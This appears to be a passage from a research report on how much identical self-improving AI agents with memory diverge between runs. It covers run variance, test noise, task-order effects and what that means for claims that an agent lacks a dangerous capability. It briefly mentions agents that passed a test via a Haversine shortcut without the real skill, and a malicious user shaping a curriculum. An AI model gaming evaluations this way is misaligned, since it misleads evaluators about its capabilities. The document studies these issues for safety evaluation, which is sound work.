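When a run ends with a snapshot that scores above the threshold, the evaluator has two things to check. The snapshot might have scored high by luck, which the evaluator can find out by testing the same snapshot more times. Or the agent might have passed without really having the skill, like the agents that estimated driving times with the Haversine formula. If the result survives both checks, the run has shown that this setup can acquire the capability, and the evaluator needs no estimate of $\tau$ and no second run.

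A run that stays below the threshold is much weaker evidence. If the threshold in the GEPA example were 70%, about one run in ten would have a true score at or above it, assuming a bell curve with an average of 60.6% and a $\tau$ of 7.4 pp. A developer who did one run and tested it until all the noise was gone would still find it below the threshold about nine times in ten, and could truthfully report a very thorough evaluation.

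One run without the dangerous skill is only weak evidence that the setup never produces it. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that no run of this setup ever acquires the skill and that one run in five does. A run without the skill is certain under the first possibility and 80% likely under the second, so seeing one should raise the developer's confidence that the skill never appears from 50% to about 56%. Seeing a run with the skill should reduce that confidence to zero.

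*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more broadly that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a system can do, because a system that fails a task may succeed after further training or with better tools. In its cybersecurity example, Project Naptime, a Google research project, changed the software through which a model worked. The same model could then exploit 71% of a set of vulnerabilities on the first attempt, and all of them when allowed several attempts.

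According to the paper, more thorough evaluation cannot simply overcome this limit. That seems right for undiscovered tools and prompts, since nobody knows how to draw a random sample of all the tricks people might invent. But the claim is too pessimistic about differences between runs, because a developer who can start one run can start twenty more from the same setup, and each is a random draw from the histories that setup produces. More runs therefore reduce this part of the uncertainty, though they don't correct for poor elicitation.

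### Averaging within a long run

In some systems, the lucky and unlucky periods of a long enough run cancel out, and a developer might expect the same of an agent. For example, you can estimate a city's average temperature by watching it for thirty years, without needing thirty copies of the city, because this year's weather has little to do with the weather three decades ago.

One long run of an agent can stand in for many separate runs only if the influence of its early history on its stored state fades. In the forgetful version of the Pólya urn described earlier, the influence of the starting point shrinks by one sixtieth with each draw. At that rate, about 119 draws from one urn provide as much information about the long-term average as one draw from a separate, independent urn, so a run of 1,190 draws is equivalent to about ten independent draws. In the original urn, chance in the early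 draws helps determine the share the urn settles on, so a run of a million draws only gives a very precise measurement of that one urn's share.

The growing variance between Zeng and colleagues' runs and the spread of the Haversine lessons both suggest that the effects of luck persist in real agents, while Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a design that forgets more can weaken this persistence. These results don't show what happens over thousands of tasks. If luck averaged out, the variance between runs would eventually level off or shrink, but Zeng and colleagues tracked it for only a handful of rounds, too few to tell.

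An evaluator could directly test whether agents' scores converge by taking two snapshots with clearly different scores and giving both agents the same long series of new tasks. If the gap closed after a few hundred tasks and stayed closed across several pairs, one run of many thousands of tasks would be informative. But this test needs at least two runs, so a developer with only one run can't use it to justify relying on that run.

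Even where luck averages out, a low average isn't enough, because an inability claim has to hold at every point in the deployment. A long run of a forgetful agent still helps, because the agent passes through both good and bad stored states and evaluators can test snapshots along the way. If the agent doesn't forget, the run may never come near the stored states that would put the agent over the threshold.

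### Borrowing an estimate from earlier experiments

A single run would be much more useful if the developer already knew that $\tau$ was small. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for questions about long conversations, reports a small spread across six repeats of its main experiment with GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero. The best and worst repeats were 0.84 percentage points apart, or 13 questions out of 1,540.

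That result is believable, but the setup leaves little room for divergence. The system reads the same conversations in every repeat, stores what they contain and answers questions about them. A wrong answer doesn't change what the system reads next, so it lacks the feedback that makes learning agents diverge.

*Evolve as a Team* (2026) is closer to the case that matters. It describes Meta-Team, a method in which a team of agents revises itself after reflecting on its work. The researchers repeated the whole process from scratch three times, and the standard deviations across runs were 1.6, 1.5 and 2.4 points on three 100-point benchmarks. They conclude that the gains are stable. A fixed team that never revised itself had standard deviations of 1.8 to 2.1 from test noise alone, so the results give no sign of a large $\tau$. With only three runs, though, the 95% intervals for Meta-Team's standard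 deviations have upper limits of 9 to 15 points. The runs support the view that Meta-Team helps on coding tasks, where it beat the fixed team by about 10 points, but they can't show that a fourth run would end up close to the other three.

Changing the memory design can greatly change how much results vary between runs, even for the same model and tasks. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a stored fact had later been updated. With a memory that retrieves entries by embedding similarity, GPT-4.1 mini had success rates of 45%, 90% and 75% in three repeats of one group of tasks. Success depended on whether the agent noticed that it had retrieved both an old and a new version of the fact. With a memory in which a language model summarizes past information, the average success rate on the same group of tasks was 98%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.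 Part of that stability comes from scores being close to 100%, which leaves them little room to vary.

The spread also depends on the model and the tasks. Ye and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with an agent without memory on WebArena, using two task orders and six groups of tasks. Memory increased the standard deviation in 8 of 12 cases with GPT-5-mini but in only 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the $\tau$ of ReasoningBank agents never exceeded 0.6 pp on spreadsheets but reached 3.9 pp on household tasks with one model.

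A borrowed estimate of $\tau$ is reasonable when the earlier experiment used the same model, the same memory design and similar tasks, with enough runs to measure the spread. For dangerous capabilities, those conditions will be hard to meet. When an agent scores close to zero on a proxy task, every run gets almost the same score, so the measured $\tau$ is tiny. That may only mean that no run has yet found the one procedure that would make the task possible, so the estimate is little guide to how much runs will differ once the skill appears.

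### Thousands of tasks, one history

One long run can contain thousands of tasks, but it is a sample of one because every task tests an agent with the same accumulated history. A developer may still count it as a large sample, since inability arguments are usually built from task results. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes the usual method, in which evaluators choose a set of tasks, run each to get a probability that the model can solve it, and combine those into an overall probability that the model has the capability. This works when the model's ability to solve a task is fixed, but the ability of an agent with memory depends on what it has stored, which can differ between runs.

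Suppose an agent fails 3,000 security exercises during one run. If the exercises are varied and the agent's memory has stopped changing much, this is strong evidence that an agent with that history rarely succeeds at them. But the 3,000 failures count as only one observation for estimating the probability that a different history would lead to success. If, after task 12, the agent stored the lesson that such exercises are hopeless without a certain tool, that lesson may have caused all 2,988 later failures.

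*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) examines how this kind of dependence affects reliability estimates, which normally assume that one task doesn't affect the next. When researchers stopped resetting a model's memory between tasks, the memory grew steadily. They used its size as a stand-in for how strongly the tasks depended on one another and added that dependence to the calculation for one set of questions. As the dependence increased, the estimated reliability for that set shifted, and the estimate for the whole model shifted in the same direction by less. Because the researchers assumed the relationship between memory size and dependence, their result shows that the estimates are sensitive to shared history but doesn't measure how strong the dependence is.

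A run of thousands of tasks is still useful, although it can't replace a second run. A short run might end before the agent has had time to learn anything dangerous, so evaluators need long runs to see gains that come late.

### How often researchers repeat their runs

Zeng and colleagues surveyed the main results tables of nine papers on methods for agents to improve their own prompts, skills, memory or code. They counted 178 columns, where a column is one benchmark with one model in one setting. None has an error bar or any other estimate of variance. Six columns, all from the same paper, average over three runs. Another 20 are reported as single runs, and the remaining 152 give one score with no run count. Zeng and colleagues assume those are also single runs, which is probably right in most cases. Ye and colleagues found that papers on web agents also report one run, with very few exceptions.

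Variation between runs also matters for the papers' own comparisons of methods. In the 171 columns that include a competing method, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 pp. The score from a single run tested once typically has a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 pp, depending on the benchmark, and a comparison between two methods includes the uncertainty in both scores.

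Several papers from 2026 put their repeated runs in appendices, which the survey leaves out. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents that learn over time, has three independent runs for two of its configurations. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), on skills for medical agents, uses separate symbols for the number of complete runs and the number of tests within each run, so readers won't confuse the two. It repeated its whole procedure for improving skills three times, and the method beat a simpler rewriting method by 8, 10 and 10 tasks, an average of 10.7 percentage points.

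Three runs are convincing there because the question is about an average and the gain is large compared with its variation. Cost is the main obstacle to doing more. Ye and colleagues considered testing every task three times in each of three runs to help separate test noise from differences between runs. They decided against it because it would have cost nine times as much as the usual single run.

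## How far the scores of identical agents have differed

Two research groups have repeated whole runs on a large scale. Ye and colleagues recorded the scores agents earned while their memories were still growing. Zeng and colleagues froze the stored state at the end of each run and tested it many times, which makes it possible to separate differences between runs (τ) from test noise (σ).

### Scores earned during a run

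Ye and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on three sets of web tasks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (910 tasks that require looking at images) and SCUBA (267 jobs in customer-management software). They ran it on each set three times without memory, three times with Agent Workflow Memory and three times with ReasoningBank. For the results here, every run had the same tasks in the same order. The three sets have 12 categories in total, so the two memory designs give 24 comparisons with the agent without memory.

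The standard deviation across runs was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons, and by more than half in 11 of those. On the 180 tasks on GitLab, a site for hosting code, the best and worst runs were 4.4 percentage points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. On the 48 tasks that span several sites, the gap grew from 2.1 to 10.4 points, or from one task to five. The gap sometimes shrank with memory, as it did on GitLab with Agent Workflow Memory, where it fell to 2.8 points.

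On shopping tasks, three more runs widened the ReasoningBank gap from 3.2 to 8.0 percentage points, but widened the gap without memory only from 3.7 to 4.3 points. With six runs each, ReasoningBank still had the larger standard deviation in five of the six WebArena categories.

None of these figures estimates τ. The agent attempts each task once per run, so the score contains all of the test noise. The score also averages over the whole task stream, including the early tasks, when the memories were nearly empty and the runs had had little time to diverge. The score can therefore vary more or less than the quality of the final stored states.

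### How much of that spread is test noise

The published results allow a rough estimate of how much the scores should vary from test noise alone. If an agent without memory passes a task with probability $p$, the variance of one attempt is $p(1-p)$, and the probability that three attempts give mixed results is $3p(1-p)$. The average variance per task can therefore be estimated as a third of the share of tasks with mixed results. Dividing this by the number of tasks gives the variance of the whole score, provided that success on one task has no effect on the others.

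On GitLab, the agent without memory passed 63.3% of tasks at least once and 45.0% all three times, so 18.3% had mixed results. A third of that is 6.1%, and dividing by 180 tasks and taking the square root gives 1.8 pp. Here are the results for all of WebArena, with the observed standard deviations recalculated to divide by two instead of three:

| WebArena category | Tasks | Expected from test noise | Observed, no memory | Observed, ReasoningBank |
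|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 187 | 1.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 1.6 pp |
| Shop administration | 182 | 1.9 pp | 1.5 pp | 2.6 pp |
| GitLab | 180 | 1.8 pp | 2.4 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Map | 109 | 2.9 pp | 1.6 pp | 4.8 pp |
| Reddit | 106 | 3.0 pp | 2.2 pp | 2.7 pp |
| Several sites | 48 | 4.3 pp | 1.2 pp | 5.2 pp |

On the tasks that span several sites, scores spread more than four times as widely with memory as without it. The three runs without memory probably scored close together by luck, since test noise alone should produce a spread of 4.3 pp. The same thing happened on SCUBA's administrator tasks, where Ye and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.3 pp without memory and about 2 pp with either memory design, while the expected test noise is 2.3 pp. The runs with memory varied more than expected from test noise alone in only about half of the 24 comparisons.

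GitLab and the map site show the clearest extra spread. After subtracting the expected noise (as variances), nearly 4 pp of spread remains in each, although an estimate from three runs is very imprecise. With six runs, the figure for GitLab falls to about 2.5 pp. The calculation also assumes that memory doesn't change the test noise, which may not be true.

The evidence that memory increases the spread is weaker still for other models. In the default task order, ReasoningBank raised the standard deviation in five of six WebArena categories with GPT-5-mini, but in only three of six with GPT-OSS-120B and three of six with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the number expected by chance. Some gaps between the best and worst ReasoningBank runs were still large. They reached 13.2 pp on Reddit with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 5.7 pp without memory, and 9.4 pp on GitLab with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 5.0 pp without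 memory.

Ye and colleagues also tried a more flexible design, in which a separate agent reviews each attempt and then edits a folder of files that can hold skills, reference notes and changes to the system prompt. They tested it with two models on eight kinds of office work. The gap between the best and worst runs was larger with memory in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and type of work. It grew most for GPT-OSS-120B on tasks in a file-storage application, from 4.7 to 14.1 pp. With memory, the overall success rate fell from 24.5% to 22.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% for GPT-5.4-mini.

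### Frozen stored states, tested repeatedly

Zeng and colleagues compared seven methods for improving an agent without changing its weights. Four store text. ReasoningBank keeps lessons, GEPA rewrites a prompt, and SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill write skill documents. The other three change the agent's *harness*, the software through which the model works. HarnessLens edits the harness's instructions, skills and tool descriptions, and Meta-Harness and AHE rewrite its code.

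The researchers used six models and four benchmarks, but not every combination. Three of the benchmarks were described earlier (SpreadsheetBench, ALFWorld and Terminal-Bench), and the fourth, OfficeQA, consists of questions about US Treasury bulletins. Each method ran 8 times per model and benchmark, or 16 times for the text methods with the small model GPT-5.4 nano. The researchers then froze the result of each run and tested it 8 or 16 times on tasks it had not learned from. In total they did 1,030 runs.

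Their estimates of τ range from 0 to 12.3 pp across 117 combinations of method, model and benchmark. Most are near the bottom of that range. About half are 1.5 pp or less, more than 60% are below 2 pp, and at least nine are 5 pp or more. For the four text methods, the estimates differ a good deal by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Median τ | Range of τ | Range of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 281 | 0.7 pp | 0.0 to 2.3 pp | 1.2 to 1.7 pp |
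| OfficeQA | 148 | 1.7 pp | 0.7 to 4.2 pp | 1.3 to 2.6 pp |
| ALFWorld | 67 | 3.0 pp | 1.5 to 7.4 pp | 1.7 to 3.3 pp |
| Terminal-Bench | 53 | 0.1 pp | 0.0 to 6.0 pp | 2.9 to 4.5 pp |

The low median on Terminal-Bench is weak evidence that runs there are alike, because test noise could easily hide a τ of 1 or 2 percentage points.

ReasoningBank is the method in this group most like a working agent's memory, because it learns from tasks as they arrive. Its τ was between 0.7 and 1.7 pp on OfficeQA and between 1.5 and 3.9 pp on ALFWorld, depending on the model. An agent whose true score is 3.9 pp higher would pass about 2.6 more of ALFWorld's 67 household tasks on average.

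The spread on SpreadsheetBench was near zero largely because the agents' memories had very little effect. ReasoningBank's average there was within 1.5 pp of the agent without memory for all six models, and slightly lower for four of them. If a memory hardly changes what an agent can do, its τ will be small however different the contents are, so a developer can't infer from this result how large τ would be for memories that do make an agent more capable.

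### The largest spreads

The largest τ values come from the two methods that rewrite code, used with GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model in the study. On SpreadsheetBench, AHE had a τ of 12.2 pp, and its average score was 54.8%, down from 58.4% for the starting harness. On OfficeQA, Meta-Harness had a τ of 12.3 pp, and its average score was 22.6%, up from 18.8%.

A single unusual run out of eight could produce either result. If seven AHE runs had ended at about 59% and one had broken its own code and ended at 25%, the average would be about 55% and the standard deviation about 12 pp. For Meta-Harness, seven runs at about 18% and one at 53% would give almost exactly the reported figures. These scores are invented, and the real ones may have been spread more evenly. But the pattern is plausible, because in both cases the seven ordinary runs would have scored very close to the starting harness.

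The standard deviation is the same in both invented cases because it doesn't depend on the direction of the difference, but the direction matters for safety. A run that scores nearly three times as high as the others could refute a claim that the agent lacks a capability, while a run that breaks its own code is a nuisance but doesn't weaken the claim. Developers who publish τ should therefore also publish the score of each run, or at least the best one.

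Large spreads also occurred with methods that don't rewrite code and with models other than the weakest. GEPA with GPT-5.4 nano on ALFWorld, the example used earlier, had a τ of 7.4 pp. SkillOpt-Lite had a τ of 6.6 pp on the same benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and GEPA had 6.0 pp on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.6 Luna. Rewriting code doesn't always cause a large spread. Meta-Harness, which rewrites code, had a τ of only 0.8 pp on SpreadsheetBench with GPT-5.4 nano.

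Each code-rewriting estimate comes from eight runs, so the true value could easily be a third lower or twice as high. The largest of 117 estimates is more likely to be too high than too low, because an estimate is more likely to be the largest if chance has inflated it. But chance alone is unlikely to have turned an ordinary τ of 1 or 2 pp into 12 pp.

### Smaller studies

*PAST-Bench* tests personal agents on families of related tasks, each in a fresh session, so an agent can carry over what it learns only through its stored state. Each test also has a matched version in which the agent can't access what it stored earlier. "Gain" is the score with stored state minus the score without it. The researchers ran the benchmark three times each for Hermes, an existing agent framework, and Hermes+, their extension of it, both with the model MiniMax-M2.7. These are the standard deviations across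 the three runs, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Ability | Hermes, score | Hermes, gain | Hermes+, score | Hermes+, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts | 5 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Reusing procedures | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Looking up stored information | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Replacing outdated information | 6 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Comparing the scores with the gains helps show where the variation comes from. When Hermes had to replace outdated information, its score varied by 6 points but its gain by only 1. The scores with and without stored state must have risen and fallen together, so differences in what the agent had stored are unlikely to be the main cause of the variation. For Hermes+, the score and the gain both varied by 9 points, as we would expect if the variation came mostly from the tests with stored state.

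The scores for looking up stored information varied by only 1 point. This may be because the benchmark puts that information into the agent's memory before the tasks begin, so every run starts with the same reference material, but three runs are too few to test this. They are also too few to show that Hermes+ is less consistent than Hermes at remembering facts. If the two were equally consistent and their scores followed a bell curve, Hermes+ would still look at least this much more variable in about a quarter of comparisons with three runs each.

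*EvoViM* (Cao, Ju and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that stores a program for remembering and comparing images, and revises the program after practice. Using the model GPT-6.1 Sol, the agent scored 66.3% on a task about recalling posters in a maze, with a standard deviation of 30.1 points. That standard deviation measures how much the score of one finished program varied over ten different mazes. It doesn't show how good a program another run would have produced, so neither it nor the other standard deviations beside the paper's main scores are estimates of τ.

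Their results show how much a single change to stored code can matter. In one task, the agent walks through a gallery and then must say where certain paintings hung. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the starting program answered "not seen" to every question and scored 25.0% on the practice episodes. The first revision stored pictures of the paintings, labelled them by location and added a tool for matching images, which raised the score to 81.3%. Another revision brought it to 100%. A different run that missed the idea behind the first revision could have ended more than 50 points behind.

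Runs sometimes find no useful ideas. Cao and colleagues compared their method with AutoMem, which revises a memory program that works with text. In five of AutoMem's 18 combinations of task and model, no proposed revision scored well enough for the agent to keep it.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) covers much longer histories, examining how memory deteriorates over 50 to 200 sessions. The 400 runs span six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models. Accuracy generally fell as the sessions accumulated, at a rate that depended on the memory system. The researchers measured how agents change with age, not how far identical agents diverge. They also generated the conversations in advance, so what an agent remembers or forgets doesn't affect its later conversations. By contrast, when a coding agent finds a useful trick, the trick changes which jobs it completes and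 what it learns from them.

### What makes τ large or small

Much of the pattern would make sense if τ depended mainly on whether runs agree about a few important discoveries. Suppose a discovery raises the score by $g$ points and each run makes it with probability $p$. If nothing else differs between runs, then

$$\tau = g\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

τ is zero when either none or all of the runs make the discovery, and largest when half of them do. A discovery worth 30 points gives a τ of 15 pp if half the runs make it and 6.5 pp if one run in twenty does.

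Zeng and colleagues' results for Meta-Harness on ALFWorld roughly follow this pattern. The starting agent could see only the last two steps of its own history, a serious handicap in household tasks that can take up to 50 steps. One run that changed only that setting gained 29 percentage points.

| Model | Starting score | Average after Meta-Harness | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 50.4% | 48.8% | 0.7 pp |
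| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.5% | 86.9% | 6.7 pp |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.8% | 97.1% | 1.3 pp |

GPT-5.4 nano showed no average gain, and its runs scored about the same. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average score was close to 100%, so nearly every run must have found the improvement. GPT-5.6 Luna had a smaller average gain, and its runs differed much more. If each Luna run had either found an improvement worth 29 pp or missed it entirely, τ would have been about 14 pp, twice the actual figure, so some runs probably got only part of the benefit.

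On this account, a model that is too weak to make a discovery and a model that always makes it both have a small τ. Some models of intermediate ability may make it in only some runs. A developer who measures a small τ on one model therefore can't assume that a slightly better model will be equally consistent.

The kind of material the agent stores probably also affects how far scores differ. Code runs whenever the agent uses it, while a written lesson has an effect only if the model follows it. When Zeng and colleagues repeated their spreadsheet experiment with the corrected grader, half of the 12 resulting skill documents contained the rule about writing plain values, but only two of the 12 made the agent write plain values. So different text can lead to the same behaviour. Small differences in code should therefore lead to different scores more often, but nobody in these studies tested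 this by storing the same improvement as text in some runs and as code in others.

A cautious rule for accepting changes can also keep runs' scores similar by preventing the runs from learning. HarnessLens returns its starting harness if no edit passes its checks, which happened in 47 of 71 runs on three benchmarks. Runs that all return the starting harness have a τ of zero. Even with this rule, HarnessLens had a τ of 7.1 pp on ALFWorld with GPT-5.4 nano.

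The results suggest that weaker models vary more between runs. Averaged over the four text methods and the three benchmarks with all six models, τ was 2.8 pp for GPT-5.4 nano, about 2 pp for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and between 1.5 and 1.9 pp for the other four. Most of GPT-5.4 nano's excess comes from ALFWorld, where it started at 48.4% and the strongest models started above 80%, so it had more room to improve. On OfficeQA, its runs were no more variable than those of the larger models. The apparent effect of model strength may therefore be partly due to how close a model already is to the maximum score.

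Identical agents can have a lot of room to improve and still end up with similar scores. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 46% of the test tasks without any stored improvements, but six of its seven methods raised its average by less than 3 pp, and most of the estimates of τ were below 2 pp.

### What nobody has measured yet

The agents in these experiments edited spreadsheets, searched documents, operated websites and tidied simulated houses. None of the experiments involved a dangerous capability. Skills for attacking computer networks or planning laboratory work may accumulate in a similar way, or they may depend more on a few hard steps, which would make scores differ more between runs. These studies include no repeated runs on such tasks, so we can't tell from them which is true.

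The task streams are also short compared with months of use. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, ReasoningBank learned from 18 to 100 tasks, depending on the benchmark, and then stopped. The web agents that Ye and colleagues studied had streams of up to several hundred tasks, but no one froze their memories at the end and tested them repeatedly. If rare discoveries cause divergence, a longer stream could increase τ by giving more runs a chance to make a discovery, or reduce it by letting the slower runs catch up.

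All the agents had fixed weights. Training a model on its own experience would add another way for runs to diverge, and Zeng and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to agents trained this way.

Another gap is that many of the repeated runs used small or cheap models, and none used the most capable commercial models of late 2026. Because rewriting a harness is expensive, Zeng and colleagues tested the code-rewriting methods with only four of their six models, and with only three on each benchmark. They have no such runs for Kimi-K3, which they describe as among the strongest models available at the time. The least-covered case is a very capable model that rewrites its own code, which is the case a developer would most want to know about.

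### A few points, or a great many

For most of the setups measured, the best guess is that two identical agents will end up within a few points of each other. The median τ of about 1.5 pp implies an average difference of less than 2 pp between two runs. Once test noise is removed, the web experiments are consistent with this in most categories, with differences of perhaps 2 to 4 pp in the categories where the agents diverged most. Differences of that size would matter little to a developer whose agent scores 30 points below a threshold.

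The exceptions are a reason to worry more, because they are large and hard to predict. At least nine of Zeng and colleagues' 117 combinations, or about one in thirteen, had a τ of 5 pp or more. This fraction isn't the probability that a new agent will be an exception, because the researchers chose methods and benchmarks for other reasons, and several of the nine share a model or a benchmark. But the exceptions show that the typical value is not a safe upper limit.

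The spread between runs can depend heavily on the harness method, as it did for GPT-5.4 nano on OfficeQA. All the methods started with the same agent, which scored 18.8%. The average was 18.5% after HarnessLens, with a τ of 0.2 pp, and 22.6% after Meta-Harness, with a τ of 12.3 pp. If the threshold for concern were 40%, no HarnessLens run would come near it, but about one Meta-Harness run in thirteen would cross it if the true scores followed a bell curve, or one in eight if they looked like the invented scores above. Yet the two averages are only about 4 points apart, and a developer who ran each method once could easily have seen two scores below 20%.

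## What the order and mix of tasks adds

The runs in those experiments learned from the same tasks, so any difference between them came from chance. Two deployed agents would also get different work. One might spend its first week on refunds and the other on damaged spreadsheets, and each would build its later memories on that early work.

### Repeating, shuffling and redrawing

Repeating one fixed task stream shows how far runs diverge by chance alone. Shuffling the order of the same tasks for each run shows how much depends on what the agent meets early. Redrawing the stream means picking new tasks from the same source for each run. Only redrawing resembles deployment, and only if the source resembles the work users will send.

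The spread between runs on redrawn streams has two parts. Let $Q_{sr}$ be the true quality of the stored state at the end of run $r$ on stream $s$. Then

$$Q_{sr} = \mu + A_s + B_{sr},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all streams and runs, $A_s$ is the amount by which stream $s$ raises or lowers that average, and $B_{sr}$ is the effect of chance in one run. If $\omega^2$ is the variance of $A_s$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between runs on the same stream (averaged over streams), then

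$$\operatorname{Var}(Q) = \omega^2 + \tau^2.$$

The stream's contribution, $\omega^2$, combines the effects of which tasks the stream contains and what order they come in. Shuffling a single set of tasks shows only the effect of order.

One run on each of several streams can't separate $\omega$ from $\tau$, because every score contains both effects. Many runs on one stream measure $\tau$ but reveal nothing about $\omega$. An evaluator who wants both needs several streams and several runs on each. Here is a made-up example, in which each score averages so many tests that test noise is negligible:

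| Stream | Scores of three runs (%) | Average | Variance within the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61, 62, 63 | 62 | 1 |
| B | 49, 52, 55 | 52 | 9 |
| C | 57, 59, 61 | 59 | 4 |

The average variance within a stream is 4.67, so the estimate of $\tau$ is 2.2 pp. The three stream averages have a variance of 26.33, but part of that is due to chance differences between runs, since each average covers only three runs. Subtracting this part, 4.67/3, leaves 24.78, so the estimate of $\omega$ is 5.0 pp. Runs that each used a different new stream would have a standard deviation of about 5.4 pp. An evaluator who had used only stream A would have reported a spread of 1 pp.

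Statisticians call this layout *nested* because each run belongs to one stream. In a *crossed* design, several agents go through the same set of streams, so an evaluator can compare the agents directly and check whether a stream that helps one agent harms another.

A developer who needs only the total spread can skip the separation and give every run a new stream. With the values above, the average of nine runs would have a standard deviation of 1.8 pp if each run had its own stream, 3.0 pp if three streams were used for three runs each, and 5.0 pp if all nine runs shared one stream.

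### Benchmarks that start with easy tasks

Researchers usually run a benchmark's tasks in numerical order, and Ye and colleagues found that the pass rate can change along the list even for an agent without memory. Averaged over 30 tasks at a time, the agent's pass rate started at around 75% in two of the three lists and fell below 40% after task 150. They suspect that the benchmarks' writers began with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones.

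An agent that learns as it goes therefore gets a curriculum that nobody intended. To find out how much this helps, Ye and colleagues shuffled WebArena's tasks twice and did three runs in each order. These are the average success rates with GPT-5-mini, with ReasoningBank in the last three columns:

| WebArena category | No memory | Default order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 45.8% | 52.8% | 42.4% | 44.4% |
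| Shop administration | 62.6% | 60.6% | 56.0% | 56.8% |
| GitLab | 53.9% | 59.3% | 45.7% | 46.3% |
| Map | 53.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| Reddit | 69.5% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Several sites | 34.0% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 28.5% |
| All tasks | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

ReasoningBank scored slightly higher than the agent without memory in the default task order, but about 4.5 points lower in the shuffled orders. Essentially all of its drop from the default order came from shopping, shop administration and GitLab tasks. Agent Workflow Memory also fell, from 54.1% in the default order to 49.1% and 49.8% in the shuffled orders.

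The two shuffles differ by 0.9 points overall. If the categories vary independently, chance alone would give that difference a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the overall scores are no evidence that one random order was more favorable than the other. Both random orders lacked something in the default order that had helped the agents.

The most obvious explanation is that the default order starts with easy tasks, but it may also put similar tasks next to each other. An agent could then use a lesson soon after writing it, and shuffling would separate those tasks. An evaluator could tell the two explanations apart by shuffling tasks only within bands of similar difficulty.

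Scoring also matters, because these scores count every task along the way. In the default order, many of the hard tasks come when the memory is fullest, while a shuffle moves some of them to when it is nearly empty. A lower score after a shuffle therefore doesn't prove that the agents ended up with worse memories. But a nearly empty memory can't explain why they scored below an agent with no memory, so some of the stored lessons must have lowered their scores.

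Ye and colleagues traced part of that harm to lessons written with too little information. They gave the model that writes the lessons the grading criteria, reports of failed clicks and a warning against advice that a browser agent can't follow. The score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffle and by 1.1 points in the second, but both scores were still below the score without memory.

The size of the loss varies with the model and the benchmark. On WebArena, the first shuffle lowered ReasoningBank's score by 3.5 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by 3.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank scored 55.6% in the default order and 56.0% and 56.4% in the shuffles, while Agent Workflow Memory lost about 2 points.

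The default task order produced the more capable agent on WebArena, so it makes the agent look more useful and is also the stricter test of an inability claim there. A malicious user could also deliberately arrange a curriculum, so a developer who tests only random orders may miss what an agent can learn from a well-chosen one.

Changes in task difficulty along the list also distort learning curves. *EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) describes a system in which a separate model, the curator, adds, edits and deletes skills after each task for an agent with fixed weights. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the success rate on a stream of 134 ALFWorld tasks was 6.3 points higher on the last 70 tasks than on the first 64, but the later tasks may have been easier. A further test avoids this problem by copying the agent after task 64 and freezing one copy's skills. On the same 70 tasks in the same order, the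 copy that kept learning scored 58.0% and the frozen copy 52.1%.

### Luck among random orders

An overall score can hide differences between task categories that cancel out. In Ye and colleagues' ReasoningBank runs, the first shuffle scored 4.4 points higher on Reddit tasks, while the second scored 4.9 points higher on map tasks. They did three runs in each order, so we can apply the estimator above to each category, using the two shuffles as the streams.

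Averaging the variances over the six categories gives about 1.7 pp for the effect of order and 2.1 pp for chance, which includes test noise. The estimate for order is very rough because it is based on two orders and comes mostly from the Reddit and map tasks, so the true value could be close to zero or several times larger.

Xiong and Tan tried more orders but report only one run for each. They gave their system the same 120 ALFWorld tasks in six orders, starting each time with no skills. The success rates were 57.5%, 56.7%, 55.8%, 57.5%, 57.5% and 54.2%. The best and worst orders differed by 3.3 percentage points, or four tasks.

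Xiong and Tan conclude that their system is not overly sensitive to order, which seems right for these tasks. The six scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 pp. Zeng and colleagues' figures for test noise on 67 ALFWorld tasks would be 1.3 to 2.5 pp if scaled to 120 tasks, although they come from other models and methods. So test noise alone could account for the whole spread. Separating the effect of order from chance would require repeated runs in each order.

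Their training procedure uses a layout that could separate the two. For each update to the curator, it takes 32 streams of ten related tasks, assigns each stream one of three agent models, and runs it eight times. It compares each run only with the other runs on the same stream, so the curator doesn't get credit for an easy stream or a strong model. This is meant to make training fair, but final scores from such runs, analysed separately for each model, would also give estimates of $\omega$ and $\tau$.

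### When order changes the ranking

Short streams can produce much larger swings. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* uses simulated trading episodes as its benchmark. In one experiment, three methods learned from the same five episodes in the original order, in reverse and in a third order. The researchers then tested the final snapshots.

SkillOpt edits a skill document and keeps an edit if it improves the average score on practice cases. SkillBoost chooses among several new versions of the document and rejects versions that do worse on too many of those cases. Consolidated Memory activates a new rule only after two episodes support it. The table gives each method's gain over an agent that stores nothing, in points on the benchmark's scale, and the number of edits that each method accepted out of ten opportunities:

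| Method | Original order | Reversed | Third order | Accepted edits |
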